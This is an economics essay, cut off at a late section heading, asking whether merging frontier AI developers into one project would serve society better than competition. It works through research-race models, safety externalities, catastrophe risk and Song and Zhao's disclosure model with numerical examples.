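# Would one consolidated AI project be better for society than competing projects?

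## The question and the ideas needed to follow it

Several companies are competing to build frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models of the day. Some people propose combining the work into one project, by merger, by government assignment or under state control. Economics offers some support for this idea. In certain models of research races (contests in which the first to finish takes all or most of the reward), society does better when one firm does the work. But racing to build frontier AI might also bring forward a catastrophe that harms everyone, including people outside the industry. It isn't obvious that the older finding still holds when this risk is included, or that it gets stronger.

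If Anthropic, OpenAI and Google stopped competing tomorrow and did all their frontier AI development inside one organisation, would people in general be better off?

### Who is at the frontier in late 2026

The strongest public models come from those three companies, and which one leads depends on the test. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra top the capabilities index of the research group Epoch AI, according to *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026). Astra also came first on professional tasks in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026). Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, follow some months behind. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the lag as the number of days since a proprietary model first reached the same score. On December 3 the lag was 93 days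 for the best open-weight model, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, and 177 days for the best American one, Amazon Ergo. Epoch AI had earlier put the average lag since January 2026 at four months. On cyber tasks, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), gives 4 to 7 months for two recent open models. All of these figures compare public models, so the real lag is longer if companies hold stronger ones privately.

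### Welfare, externalities, hazard rates and equilibrium

Welfare is everyone's benefits minus everyone's costs. If a project earns its owner $5 billion and does $8 billion of damage to other people, it lowers welfare by $3 billion, even though the owner would choose to go ahead.

That $8 billion is an externality, meaning a cost or benefit that falls on people other than the one who decides. Wioletta Dziuda, who models AI races, gave the most relevant example here to UChicago Harris (2026), the University of Chicago's public policy school. She said a catastrophe would hit other firms "whether they're in the market or not". It would also hit everyone else. The safety externality is the part of the risk from a developer's speed that falls on others. Gan (2026) describes the resulting incentive in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*. A lab that speeds up benefits from arriving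 earlier but bears only part of the danger it adds.

A hazard rate is the chance per unit of time that an event happens, given that it hasn't happened yet. In Gan's example, a hazard of 1% a month for a year gives a probability of catastrophe of about 11%, slightly less than 12% because each month's 1% applies only if the earlier months passed without a catastrophe.

An equilibrium is a set of choices in which no developer would gain by changing only its own choice. In an example with invented numbers, two developers compete for a prize worth 100, and each can go fast or be careful. Each developer that goes fast adds 10 percentage points to the chance of a catastrophe, which would destroy the prize.

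- If both are careful, each has an even chance of the prize, worth 50.
- If only one goes fast, it wins 80% of the time. Its expected payoff is 0.9 × 80 = 72, and the careful one's is 0.9 × 20 = 18.
- If both go fast, each gets 0.8 × 50 = 40.

Each developer does better by going fast, whether the other goes fast (40 against 18) or not (72 against 50). So in equilibrium both go fast and get 40 each, although each would get 50 if neither did.

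Rivals don't always reach an equilibrium like this. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two firms whose profits both end permanently if a disaster occurs. When neither firm is ahead, both sometimes pause without government involvement. "Competition" therefore means that developers choose separately, and how fast they go is a result of the model rather than part of the definition.

### Four ways to organise the work

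The two-developer example is enough to show how the main arrangements differ.

- Competing developers each choose their own spending, speed and safety, for their own profit. In the example, both go fast.
- One profit-seeking project has a single owner who chooses everything. This owner gains nothing from business stealing, meaning a gain to one firm that is only a loss to its rivals, because there are no rivals. The owner also bears the whole of the industry's loss in a catastrophe. With one team, care is worth 100 and speed 0.9 × 100 = 90, so the owner is careful.
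- Under a common rule, the developers stay separate, but one limit on speed or safety binds them all. A rule that requires care gives each of them 50. It needs enforcement, because a developer that secretly goes fast while the other obeys gets 72.
- A planner is an imaginary decision-maker who chooses whatever maximises welfare. Economists use the planner as a benchmark.

With the numbers used so far, the single owner and the common rule both look as good as the planner, but a small change makes the owner and the planner choose differently. Suppose that going fast gets the product to market early enough to add 30 to its value, and that a catastrophe would do 1,000 worth of harm to everyone outside the industry. The single owner compares 0.9 × 130 = 117 with 100 and goes fast. A planner also subtracts the expected harm, 10% of 1,000, which leaves 17, and chooses care. They differ because the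 merger removed the rivalry between developers but didn't make the owner count harm to the public.

Even then, the single owner runs a 10% risk, compared with 20% for two fast competitors. But this advantage comes from the assumption that two fast teams are twice as dangerous as one. If the danger depended on how quickly the technology advances rather than on the number of teams, the single project would be no safer than the competitors in this version of the example.

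A common rule can also ignore effects on people outside the labs, depending on who writes it. The rule in Gan's model maximises the labs' combined payoff. Gan points out that this joint-profit benchmark is not a social optimum, because it leaves out customers' gains and any catastrophe losses beyond the labs' own stakes. A regulator who counted those losses might set a stricter limit. Not every industry agreement is a common rule on speed. In September 2026 Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip company Nvidia signed a White House accord on safety controls and audits. As Gan notes, the accord is voluntary and doesn't limit how fast the companies develop AI.

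### Falling short of the planner

Many models of AI races compare competitors with a planner. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), for example, finds that competing developers are always earlier than a planner to deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of cognitive tasks. The resulting loss of welfare grows with the harm global ruin would cause.

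A result like this does not by itself justify merging the developers. It shows that competition is worse than an ideal, but a merger would put a real company in charge, with its own profits to look after. The economist Harold Demsetz objected to this kind of inference in a 1969 essay, which Conversable Economist (2021), an economics blog, quotes at length. He called it the "nirvana approach", which finds a gap between the ideal and the existing arrangement and then concludes that the existing arrangement is inefficient. The alternative is to compare arrangements that could actually exist and ask which one comes closest to the ideal. The same objection applies equally to common rules, since real regulators write and enforce them, and to government-run projects, since a state is not an ideal planner either.

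In a classic case, competition falls short of the planner and a single firm does worse still. In *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*, Arrow (1962) asked how much an inventor would gain from finding a cheaper way to make an existing product. To illustrate his general argument, suppose buyers purchase 100 units minus one for every dollar of the price, and an invention cuts the cost of making a unit from $60 to $50.

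1. In a competitive industry the price before the invention is $60 and firms sell 40 units. The inventor can charge them a royalty of $10 a unit, which brings in $400.
2. A monopolist sells 20 units at $80 before the invention, for a profit of $400. Afterwards it sells 25 units at $75, for a profit of $625. The invention is worth only $225 to the monopolist, who was already earning $400 without it.
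3. A planner would sell at the new cost of $50. Buyers would save $10 on each of the original 40 units and get some benefit from 10 more, for a total gain of $450.

If the invention costs $300 to develop, an inventor serving a competitive industry develops it and a monopolist doesn't. If it costs $430, only the planner develops it. Someone who compared only competition with the planner would see a real shortfall ($400 against $450) and might prescribe a monopoly, which would make the shortfall worse.

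Arrow's result doesn't settle the question for AI. In his competitive case, a single inventor licenses to many producers, so there is no race between inventors. Several inventors pursuing the same prize could easily spend too much in total, and the research race models that favour one firm rely on that possibility. Arrow also assumes that an invention, once paid for, is beneficial and can't end in disaster. His logic still applies to AI, though. To show that one private project is better than competition, a model has to include the private project and work out what its owner would do.

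### Spending, timing and safety

A single project could change three things, and it needn't move them all in the same direction.

Merging AI projects could change how much the industry spends. It could save money by reducing duplication, where several teams do work that one could have done almost as quickly and with almost the same chance of success. It could also lead the industry to spend too little, as Arrow worried monopolists would.

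Consolidation could also affect when the technology arrives. An owner with no rivals has less reason to hurry, but a merged project would have more chips than any of the companies it replaced. Forethought's research note *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) argues that pooling computing power would speed up the work, while bureaucracy and weaker innovation would slow it down. The net effect could be faster or slower development.

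How safe the technology is when it arrives depends partly on timing, since a later arrival can allow more safety research, and partly on how developers divide their resources. In Gan's model, a lab can use each chip to serve customers, train stronger models or support safety research, but only one of these at a time.

Models tend to hold one or two of these fixed, which makes their results easy to misread. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, find that splitting the industry among more firms shifts a fixed pool of resources from safety towards speed. This result covers timing and safety, but because the pool is fixed, it can't show whether competitors spend too much overall. Gan fixes the share of computing power that goes to safety and lets speed vary. Arrow's comparison covers only the incentive to spend. So if a model finds that one firm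 avoids wasteful spending, we still know little about whether its AI would be safer. Nor does a finding that its AI would be safer show whether the firm would spend the right amount.

### Why early arrival is usually a gain, and when it becomes a loss

Economists normally count the earlier arrival of a good invention as a benefit. People get more years of use from it, and they also tend to value a benefit now above the same benefit later. Gan's model discounts later benefits by 0.25% a month, or about 3% a year, so the whole payoff is worth 0.25% more if it arrives a month sooner.

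Catastrophic risk can make waiting worthwhile. If the extra month of waiting would have cut the chance of losing everything by one percentage point, skipping it gains a quarter of a percent of the expected payoff and loses roughly one percent. In Gan's model, each further month of delay raises the labs' combined payoff as long as the reduction in risk outweighs the loss from discounting. At a discount rate of 0.25% a month, a small reduction in risk is enough.

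For the public as well, a small added risk may outweigh the benefit of getting advanced AI sooner, on some estimates. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, starts from the roughly $10 million at which US policymakers value a life. At that value, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than a year of US output per head. Suppose, generously, that advanced AI would double everyone's income on the day it arrived. Getting it a year sooner would then be worth about one extra year of output per head, or less than $100,000. On these numbers, a year's head start isn't worth an additional 1% chance that everyone dies.

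There are two good objections to this sum. The first is that AI might save lives as well as raise incomes. If it cured diseases that would otherwise kill one person in a hundred each year, a year's delay would cost about as many lives as the 1% risk, and early arrival would come out ahead once the income was added. (Against this, the $10 million covers people now alive, while an extinction would also prevent every later generation.)

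The second objection is that delay helps only if it makes the arrival safer. Slower development gives safety researchers more time before each new level of capability, but it also means more months of living with models that are already dangerous. In Gan's calibration, if the extra months add nothing to safety knowledge, delay only lengthens that exposure, and neither racing labs nor a common rule would slow development. The case for delay therefore depends heavily on how much each extra month adds to safety knowledge, and Gan's figure for that comes from an illustrative scenario, not measurement.

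Arrow's complaint was that a monopolist has little reason to hurry. That is a problem when the invention is a cheaper way of making something, but if waiting does help, it may be an advantage when developing the invention early is dangerous.

### One project in one country still has rivals

Most reasoning about a single owner assumes that it has no rivals left. A project that covers only one country or group of allies would still have rivals. If every American developer merged, Chinese developers would carry on, and by Raschka's measure at least one of them is about three months behind the best public American model. The race would then be between national projects, with fewer and larger contestants.

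How hard such a project raced would depend largely on its lead. Forethought argues that a bigger American lead would give the United States more room to slow down later, so pooling chips to pull ahead could reduce racing. But China might respond by centralising too, which could leave the lead unchanged or shrink it. Slowing down at the crucial moment might also be harder politically if the reason for the merger had been to beat China. Forethought considers the overall effect on racing between the two countries unclear. A common rule that binds only domestic developers has a similar weakness, because it can stop American companies from racing each other but leaves foreign companies free to go as fast as they like.

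## A research race model in which assigning one firm beats competition

*Dynamic R&D Competition under Uncertainty and Strategic Disclosure* (Song and Zhao, 2016) compares assigning a research project to one firm with assigning it to two competing firms. Suppose the government making this choice faces no foreign rivals, and nobody knows whether the research can succeed. In the model, one firm is sometimes more likely to finish the project than two, because competing firms give up too soon rather than because they rush or cut corners.

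### A project that may be impossible

The project has two stages. Song and Zhao's illustration is a new fighter jet, for which a firm must first invent a new kind of engine. Stage 1 is either solvable or impossible, and the answer is the same for both firms. Six numbers describe the contest:

- α (alpha) is the prior belief, meaning the probability that both firms give at the start to stage 1 being solvable.
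- H is the rate at which a firm solves stage 1 if it is solvable. With H = 1 per year, a firm that works for a year has a 63% chance of solving it.
- c is what each firm pays per year to keep working on stage 1.
- p1 and p2 are the rewards for stage 1 and stage 2.
- μ (mu) is the rate at which a firm solves stage 2. This stage is always solvable and costs nothing to work on, so a firm that has solved stage 1 never quits.

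A firm that solves stage 1 can disclose the solution, for example by filing a patent, or keep it secret. If it discloses before its rival has a solution, it collects all of p1, but the rival learns the solution and both start on stage 2 with equal chances of winning p2. If it keeps the solution secret, it can work on stage 2 alone, but its rival may also solve stage 1, which would leave each firm expecting only half of the rewards. Either firm can quit at any time, but it can't come back, and its rival doesn't see it leave.

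### When a lone firm gives up

The first case is a single firm with α = 0.8, H = 1 per year, total rewards (p1 + p2) of $10 million and a running cost of $6 million a year. At the start, the firm expects to earn 0.8 × 1 × $10 million = $8 million a year, so the work is worth its cost.

Each month without a solution is some evidence that there isn't one. After t years of failure, the firm's belief that stage 1 is solvable has fallen to

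α e^(−Ht) / (α e^(−Ht) + 1 − α).

The firm starts with odds of 4 to 1 that stage 1 is solvable. A solvable problem remains unsolved after t years of work with probability e^(−Ht), and an impossible one always remains unsolved, so t years without success multiply the odds by e^(−Ht). After six months without success, the odds are about 2.4 to 1, so the firm believes stage 1 is solvable with probability 71%.

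The firm quits when its belief times H(p1 + p2) falls to c. Here that happens after about 0.98 years, when its belief reaches 0.6, or odds of 1.5 to 1. The odds have then shrunk to 0.375 times their starting value, so the firm's chance of solving stage 1 before quitting is 0.8 × (1 − 0.375) = 0.5.

So the firm maximizes its own expected profit by abandoning a problem that it still thinks is probably solvable. In 30% of all cases, it abandons a problem that more work would have solved, and in another 20% it abandons one that really was impossible. If the public would gain much more than $10 million from the product, the firm stops too early for the public's good.

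### Why firms hide late successes

With two firms and no secrets, beliefs would fall twice as fast, because each firm would learn from its rival's failures as well as its own, but the firms can keep secrets. Song and Zhao prove that the game has exactly one symmetric equilibrium (both firms follow the same plan). In it, a firm discloses a solution it finds before a certain date and hides one it finds later. If it still has no solution by a second date, it quits.

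Song and Zhao's example shows why the firms behave like this. The rewards are p1 = 1 and p2 = 0.2. A firm that discloses immediately gets p1 and an even chance of p2, worth 1.1 in total. If it finds the solution just before its rival is due to quit, it can stay silent until the rival leaves and collect the full 1.2, whereas disclosing would let the rival compete for stage 2. Early in the race, silence is a bad choice because the rival still has plenty of time to solve stage 1, and if it does, the silent firm can expect only 0.6.

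The secretive phase lasts for ln[H(p1 + p2) / (Hp1 − μp2)] / (H + μ), unless the firms quit sooner. With H = 1 and μ = 0.5, this is about 0.19 years. The formula requires Hp1 > μp2, which Song and Zhao assume because firms would otherwise have no reason to disclose.

During this phase a firm that hears nothing can't tell whether its rival has failed or has succeeded and is hiding it. That has two effects on its willingness to continue:

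- The rival may already have a solution, in which case the firm's own success would earn only half as much. This is a reason to quit.
- The rival's silence is weaker evidence that stage 1 is impossible, so the firm's belief falls more slowly. This is a reason to stay.

### The condition that favours one firm

Which effect is larger depends on the running cost, c. Song and Zhao show that one firm is more likely to succeed than two when c > H(p1 + p2)/2, and less likely when c is below that amount.

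To see where the one half comes from, suppose a firm learned that its rival had secretly solved stage 1. The firm would be certain that stage 1 is solvable, but its own success would be worth only half of the total rewards, so it would expect to earn H(p1 + p2)/2 a year by continuing. If c is higher than this, the firm would quit immediately. The possibility of a hidden solution then makes staying less attractive, and the two firms stop before they have together done as much research as a lone firm would have. If c is lower, the same possibility is a reason to stay.

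Firms also have to be willing to start, which requires αH(p1 + p2) > c. Putting the two conditions together gives

αH(p1 + p2) > c > H(p1 + p2)/2,

which is possible only if α is above one half. In the $10 million example, one firm does better if the running cost is between $5 million and $8 million a year. With α = 0.6 the range would be $5 million to $6 million, and at α = 0.5 it disappears. The case for one firm therefore needs a project that looks promising at the start, and is so expensive that even a lone firm would abandon it while still thinking it would probably work.

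Song and Zhao measure welfare only by the probability that the research succeeds. They justify this by assuming that society can't do without the final product and that research costs are trivial in comparison. The measure doesn't account for delays, such as success coming a year later, or for any damage the product might do.

They also consider a society that puts a finite value on the product, higher than the firms' rewards, and cares about research costs. A lone firm then stops too early for society. When running costs are high, two firms stop earlier still, so one firm remains the better choice. When costs are low, the answer depends on whether the product is valuable enough to justify the extra research that two firms do. (At this point the paper prints its inequalities the wrong way round, contradicting its own main result.)

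### How large is the difference?

In Song and Zhao's example, α = 0.8 and the running cost is either 0.8 or 0.2. The threshold H(p1 + p2)/2 is 0.6, so one firm should be better at the higher cost and two firms at the lower cost. The research times below come from their example, and the chances of success are calculated from those times.

| Running cost | Arrangement | Total research before giving up (firm-years) | Calendar time (years) | Chance of success |
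|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | One firm | 0.693 | 0.693 | 40.0% |
| 0.8 | Two firms | 0.588 | 0.294 | 35.6% |
| 0.2 | One firm | 2.996 | 2.996 | 76.0% |
| 0.2 | Two firms | 3.074 | 1.537 | 76.3% |

Neither gap is very large. One firm does better by about 4 percentage points when research is expensive, and two firms do better by only 0.3 points when it's cheap. But competition is much quicker in both cases because two teams work at once, so a government that cared about speed might well prefer two firms even at the higher cost.

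It could also merge the two firms and keep both teams. A merger would double both the rate of progress and the running cost, so the merged project would stop at the same level of belief as a lone firm. It would do the same 0.693 firm-years of research in half the time.

There is a problem with the paper's assumptions. One of them requires early disclosure to be an equilibrium even for firms that start with a belief of exactly one half. Such firms would expect to earn at most H(p1 + p2)/2 a year, so they would only start if c were below that amount. Taken literally, the assumption rules out every case in which one firm wins, including the example with a cost of 0.8. (One side of the printed inequality comes to 0.37 in this example, and it needs to be at least 1.21.)

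This looks more like a badly stated assumption than a mistaken result. Replacing one half with the actual prior of 0.8 lowers the requirement from 1.21 to 0.30, which the example meets. A direct calculation also shows that neither firm in the example wants to leave before 0.294 years, when its expected reward, which starts at 0.96 a year, falls to the running cost of 0.8. But whenever α is above one half, the paper's general proof that firms don't leave early relies on the assumption as printed, so it doesn't cover the high-cost cases. The later journal version, Song and Zhao (2021), *Dynamic R&D competition under uncertainty and strategic disclosure*, keeps the conclusion that high research costs favour a single firm.

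### Would a disclosure rule do the same job?

Secrecy causes the early exit, so a government might not need to choose one firm. If a rule forced both firms to disclose any stage 1 solution immediately, neither would have to worry that the other had secretly succeeded. Song and Zhao show that, with perfect information, the two firms together would do exactly as much research as a lone firm. In the high-cost example, each would work for about 0.35 years. Their chance of success would be 40%, the same as a lone firm's, but the research would take about half as long.

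Enforcement would be difficult because an inspector would have to notice a breakthrough that a firm can profit from hiding. A firm that solves stage 1 shortly before its rival is due to quit earns 1.2 by hiding the solution and 1.1 by disclosing it.

Other models also find that competitors may stop too early, for somewhat different reasons. In Moscarini and Squintani (2007), *Competitive Experimentation with Private Information*, each firm receives a private hint about how promising the research is before the race begins. A firm with a discouraging hint can't see its rival's encouraging one, so it leaves too soon. If the two hints are similar, both firms stay too long, because each sees the other still in the race and overestimates how encouraging its hint was. On average there is too little research if the planner discounts later research heavily enough. The best arrangement in the model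 is a single organisation that pools both firms' information, runs both laboratories in parallel and closes them at the same moment, which is different from assigning the work to one firm and closing the other. Because the finding of too little research depends on heavy discounting, it is also less persuasive for a technology where some delay might be useful.

Dosis and Muthoo (2019), in *Experimentation in Dynamic R&D Competition*, remove the secrecy. Their firms see each other's results and can return after stopping. Early exit still happens if the product is valuable enough, because a firm that falls behind then stays in the race and cuts into the leader's expected profit. Leading is worth less, so firms are less willing to pay for the uncertain first stage, and each would rather let the other bear the cost. A disclosure rule wouldn't cure this. (The same firms also duplicate each other's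 work at other points in the race.)

A leader that wants its rival to quit may also have reason to disclose its progress. Gill (2008), in *Strategic Disclosure of Intermediate Research Results*, points out that firms often publish interim findings or show prototypes at trade shows. Such news can persuade a rival that it's too far behind to bother continuing.

### Are AI developers close to quitting?

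Song and Zhao's argument for one firm matters for AI only if competing developers might abandon the work too early. Current spending suggests that the largest companies are nowhere near this. Meta, Microsoft, Alphabet and Amazon expect capital spending of $720 billion to $740 billion between them in 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Four Tech Giants Forecast Up to $740 Billion in 2026 Capital Spending* (2026). Together with Oracle, they have committed themselves to more than $3 trillion of future spending, as IT之家's *AI基建掀起军备竞赛* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Bloomberg report, sets out. Alphabet's share is above $1 trillion, nearly eight times the figure a year earlier. (Some of the total goes on other things, such as Meta's consumer hardware and content licences at Alphabet and Amazon.)

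One could read these figures the other way. High running costs are what favour a single firm in the model, and IT之家 also reports that free cash flow at both Alphabet and Meta has turned negative. But the model compares the cost with the expected reward, and companies that sign leases running for up to 30 years presumably expect a very large reward. The commitments themselves also make quitting less likely. In the model, c is money that a firm saves by leaving. If a company has to pay for a data centre whether or not it carries on with frontier AI, that payment isn't a saving, and the relevant c is smaller than the headline spending. (It's not zero, since the company might be able to rent the data centre to someone else.)

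Early exit seems more plausible for smaller developers that depend on outside investors, or for the whole industry after a crash in AI shares. Even then, the case for assigning one firm depends on whether the remaining developers would do less research in total than that firm would, which is a much stronger condition than a developer dropping out.

### The other assumptions

Several other features of the model fit frontier AI badly:

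- In the model, beliefs fall until somebody solves stage 1. AI developers produce a stream of partial successes, and a better model is usually a reason to think that further progress is possible. Firms that keep getting good news don't drift towards quitting.
- A firm in the model can hide its solution for as long as it likes. AI companies do keep methods and unreleased models secret, but once they release a model, every rival knows what is possible, and open-weight developers catch up within months.
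- The model's rewards go to whoever is first, apart from ties. Several AI companies sell competing models at the same time, so coming second is worth something, and a developer that falls behind has more reason to stay.
- Stage 2 is free in the model. Turning a research idea into a frontier AI product takes huge amounts of computing power, so a developer could solve the scientific problem and still run out of money.
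- The model has two identical firms facing one problem. There are more AI developers than that, with different budgets and to some extent different approaches. Song and Zhao's journal version allows for unequal firms, and their original paper leaves larger numbers of firms and multiple research paths to future work. If developers try different approaches, failure by one is only weak evidence that the others will fail too.

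The first three make early exit less of a worry. The fourth makes it more of a worry, but at a stage where Song and Zhao's result doesn't apply. The fifth could go either way. Their specific reason for preferring one firm therefore seems weak for frontier AI as a whole.

The model might apply better to a narrower project, such as developing an expensive method for verifying that an AI model is safe. Nobody would know in advance whether the method could work, completing it would clearly be good, and companies might well drop it early. But rivals could probably copy a successful method, so each company would be tempted to let another pay for it. This incentive is closer to Dosis and Muthoo's explanation than to Song and Zhao's. A publicly funded team could address the problem without the companies merging.

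Firms in the model also can't go faster by spending less on safety, because each works at the fixed rate H or not at all. The result therefore isn't evidence that racing is dangerous or that a single AI project would be more careful.

### If success could be a catastrophe

Song and Zhao count every success as a gain. To test this assumption, suppose that the finished technology is worth 100 to the public but carries a 10% chance of a catastrophe that would do 500 in harm. The expected harm is 50, which leaves a net value of 50. One firm is still better in the high-cost example, where it succeeds 40.0% of the time and produces an expected benefit of 20.0, compared with 35.6% and 17.8 for two firms.

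Now suppose the catastrophe would do 1,500 in harm. The expected harm rises to 150, and the net value of success becomes −50. If the firms ignore harm to outsiders, they behave exactly as before, so one firm now produces an expected loss of 20.0 and two firms a loss of 17.8. The ranking has reversed, and the single firm is now more dangerous because it is less likely to give up early and so more likely to finish.

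In that case, the best outcome would be for nobody to finish. A planner in Song and Zhao's framework starts the research only if α × H × (net value of success) is greater than the running cost, c. When c is 0.8 in their units, the net value has to be above 1.0. The firms start because their private rewards are 1.2, regardless of how the product affects everyone else. If its net value to society is 0.5, either one firm or two competing firms will start a project that the planner would refuse. Assigning the work to a single firm doesn't fix this, but a tax or a legal limit might.

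These calculations assume the same chance of catastrophe whoever does the work. If the chance differs, that difference can easily matter more than persistence. Suppose a catastrophe causes a loss of 1,500 and its chance, once the technology exists, is 10% with two competitors but 6% with a single project. The single project's success then has a net value of 100 − 90 = 10, which gives an expected benefit of 4.0, compared with an expected loss of 17.8 under competition. If the single project is the careless one and the two chances are swapped, it produces an expected loss of 20.0, while competition produces an expected gain of about 3.6. In the low-cost example, where two firms are ahead by only 0.3 percentage points, a tiny difference in safety would decide which arrangement is better.

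## Duplicated, hurried and diverse research in the wider theory of races

In Song and Zhao's model, firms work at a fixed rate and may quit too soon. Most older models of research races let firms choose how much to spend, and the usual concern in them is instead that rivals spend too much, too hurriedly, on the same work. If so, a single project could save money even where no firm is close to quitting. But competitors sometimes spend too little, and several organisations may try more methods than one would. None of the models below includes any danger from the invention itself.

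### Paying for the whole prize

Suppose a discovery is worth $100 million, both to the firm that makes it first and to society, and that a rival will make it in ten months. A firm that could finish in nine months would win the $100 million. Society would get the discovery one month earlier, which is worth about $0.4 million at an interest rate of 5% a year. The firm would be willing to spend tens of millions of dollars to save that month, although nearly all of its gain would be business stealing.

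This gap doesn't depend on the details of how research works. *Distributional Competition* (Whitmeyer, 2026) lets each firm choose any pattern of possible finishing dates, at a cost, and proves that competitors finish too early. By any given date, each firm is at least as likely to have finished as a planner would want. But the planner has to give every firm the same instructions, so the result doesn't show that one firm would do better than several. The model also leaves out any benefit to the public beyond the value of the prize.

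### When a second team is wasteful

Take a team that has a success rate of 0.5 a year and costs $10 million a year until somebody makes the discovery. On average it needs two years and spends $20 million. A second, identical team could have very different effects:

- If the teams work independently, their success rates add up to 1 a year. The expected wait falls to one year. Two teams cost $20 million a year, so expected spending is still $20 million.
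- If both teams follow the same path, running the same experiments in the same order, they finish at the same moment. The expected wait is still two years and expected spending doubles to $40 million.

The share of a second team's spending that is wasteful duplication can range from none to all, depending on how much its work overlaps with the first team's. Most real rivals are somewhere in between, so adding up the budgets of competing companies doesn't show how much they waste.

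The second, independent team adds nothing to the total cost only because all spending stops when one team succeeds. If each team also needs a $20 million laboratory before it can start, the second team adds $20 million and saves a year. The two best-known models of research races differ on whether all costs stop when a team succeeds.

### Up-front costs, running costs and too many firms

In the model of Loury (1979), in *Market Structure And Innovation*, a firm pays for all its research at the start. It invests x, which buys a success rate of h(x). Its rivals have a combined success rate of a, and the interest rate is r. The first to succeed earns V a year forever, which is worth V/r. The firm's expected payoff is

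V·h(x) / (r(a + r + h(x))) − x.

The fraction h(x)/(a + r + h(x)) is the firm's chance of winning, discounted because the prize comes later. Adding rivals raises a and lowers that chance, so each firm invests less. The discovery still arrives sooner, because the additional firms more than make up for the cuts.

Loury identifies two sources of waste. For any given number of firms, each invests more than would maximise their combined payoff, because it ignores how its progress reduces its rivals' chances of winning. Too many firms also enter. If very small laboratories are inefficient, firms keep joining until the expected profit is zero, when their combined costs equal the expected value of the prize.

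Lee and Wilde (1980), in *Market Structure And Innovation A Reformulation*, treat x as a yearly cost that ends when anyone succeeds, and add a fixed cost F. With V now standing for the value of the prize itself, the payoff becomes

(V·h(x) − x) / (a + h(x) + r) − F.

This reverses one of Loury's results, and each firm now spends more per year when it has more rivals. A firm compares winning now with staying in the race, and staying is worth less when there are more rivals. An extra competitor therefore adds its own spending and raises everyone else's.

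The table applies this formula to the numbers from the duplication example, with a $100 million prize, a 5% interest rate and a $20 million laboratory for each firm. The teams are independent and, for simplicity, each firm's effort is fixed.

| Firms | Expected wait | Expected profit per firm ($ million) | Combined profit ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 years | 52.7 | 52.7 |
| 2 | 1 year | 18.1 | 36.2 |
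| 3 | 8 months | 5.8 | 17.4 |
| 4 | 6 months | −0.5 | −2.0 |

Three firms enter because a fourth would lose money, but one firm would be best if society gains only the $100 million. The second firm expects to make $18.1 million but reduces the first firm's expected profit by $34.6 million, so its entry lowers their combined expected profit by $16.5 million.

The best number of firms depends heavily on what a laboratory costs and what the discovery is worth to society, so this isn't a general argument for one firm. If a laboratory cost $2 million, two firms would be best, but 39 would enter. If it cost $20 million and the discovery was worth $1 billion to society, two would again be best. If the discovery was worth $2 billion, three would be best, which is how many would enter anyway, and at $3 billion too few would enter.

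Innovations often bring society much more than they earn the innovator. Case studies of 17 industrial innovations, led by the economist Edwin Mansfield and published in 1977, estimated a median yearly return of 56% for society and 25% for the innovator.

Frontier AI requires large up-front spending on data centres, so each additional competitor is expensive. But the same chips can also serve customers, so not all of that spending is due to the race.

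### What the runner-up gets

In the races described so far, the loser receives nothing. *Rent Dissipation in R&D Races* (Doraszelski, 2008) shows how much the results depend on this assumption. Two identical firms choose how hard to work, and Doraszelski compares their choices with the joint-profit benchmark, which is what a single owner running both laboratories would choose.

When the winner takes everything, each firm works about twice as hard as a single owner would want (0.1667 against 0.0853 in the paper's units). The discovery takes three years on average instead of almost six, and the firms lose about 12% of the value they could have had together.

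If the loser can copy the discovery immediately, at no cost, and earn as much as the winner, each firm would rather let the other do the work. Effort falls to little more than half of what a single owner would choose (0.0726 against 0.1290), and the discovery takes about seven years instead of just under four.

Doraszelski proves that firms switch from overspending to underspending when the payoff from losing exceeds the value of still being in the race. Solving the equations for these numbers shows that the switch happens when second place is worth about 52% as much as first.

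It's unclear which side of this line frontier AI is on. Coming second is clearly worth something, but spending depends on what the companies expect. If their leaders believe that the first to build a much more powerful system will take nearly everything, they will overspend in the way Doraszelski describes, even if they are wrong.

A single owner would fix either problem for the firms, but not necessarily for the public. In the winner-take-all example, competing firms put in about the right amount of effort for society if the discovery is worth roughly three times the winner's prize. A merger would then halve that effort and leave the public worse off. With free copying, a merger raises effort, which also benefits the public.

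Governments could also keep the firms separate and change their rewards. Doraszelski shows that there is always some combination of payments to the winner and the loser that leads two competing firms to choose the effort the planner would choose. In one example, the discovery is worth 0.23 to society, and the firms work too hard if the winner receives all of that value. Cutting the prize to about 0.11 corrects this.

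### Starting early, waiting and dropping out

Competition doesn't always make firms start research sooner. *Strategic Delay in a Real Options Model of R&D Competition* (Weeds, 1999) studies two firms that can each begin an expensive, irreversible research project. The value of the patent goes up and down, so a lone firm would wait until it was high enough.

A firm that waits when it has a rival risks pre-emption, meaning that the other firm starts first. In some cases this fear shortens the wait, and one firm starts before the other. In other cases both firms wait longer than a lone firm would, because each knows that if it starts, its rival will start immediately and they will be in a costly race. Greater uncertainty about the patent's value makes this long wait more likely. The long wait is also the best outcome for the two firms jointly, so an owner who merged them and kept both laboratories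 would wait just as long.

A small head start can also end a race. Dasgupta and Stiglitz (1980) found that when luck plays no part in research, a firm with a tiny advantage can drive out its rivals. *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races*, by Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues, extends this to research where luck matters. In their model, research is profitable for one firm but not for two that both persist, and a firm's chance of success grows with its experience. The firm that started slightly earlier will be the first to reach the point where carrying on is worthwhile whatever its rival does. The rival foresees that it will have to leave by then, so it leaves at once, even if its chance of winning is almost as good as the leader's.

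In that case competition produces a single project without a merger, and nobody duplicates the work. But this result doesn't hold if the follower can leapfrog the leader, which can happen when the project has several stages or when firms learn about each other's spending only after a delay. Firms that are nearly level then compete hard until one pulls far enough ahead. Frontier AI seems closer to this second case, since it advances in stages and the companies hide much of their work.

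### Crowding onto the easier project

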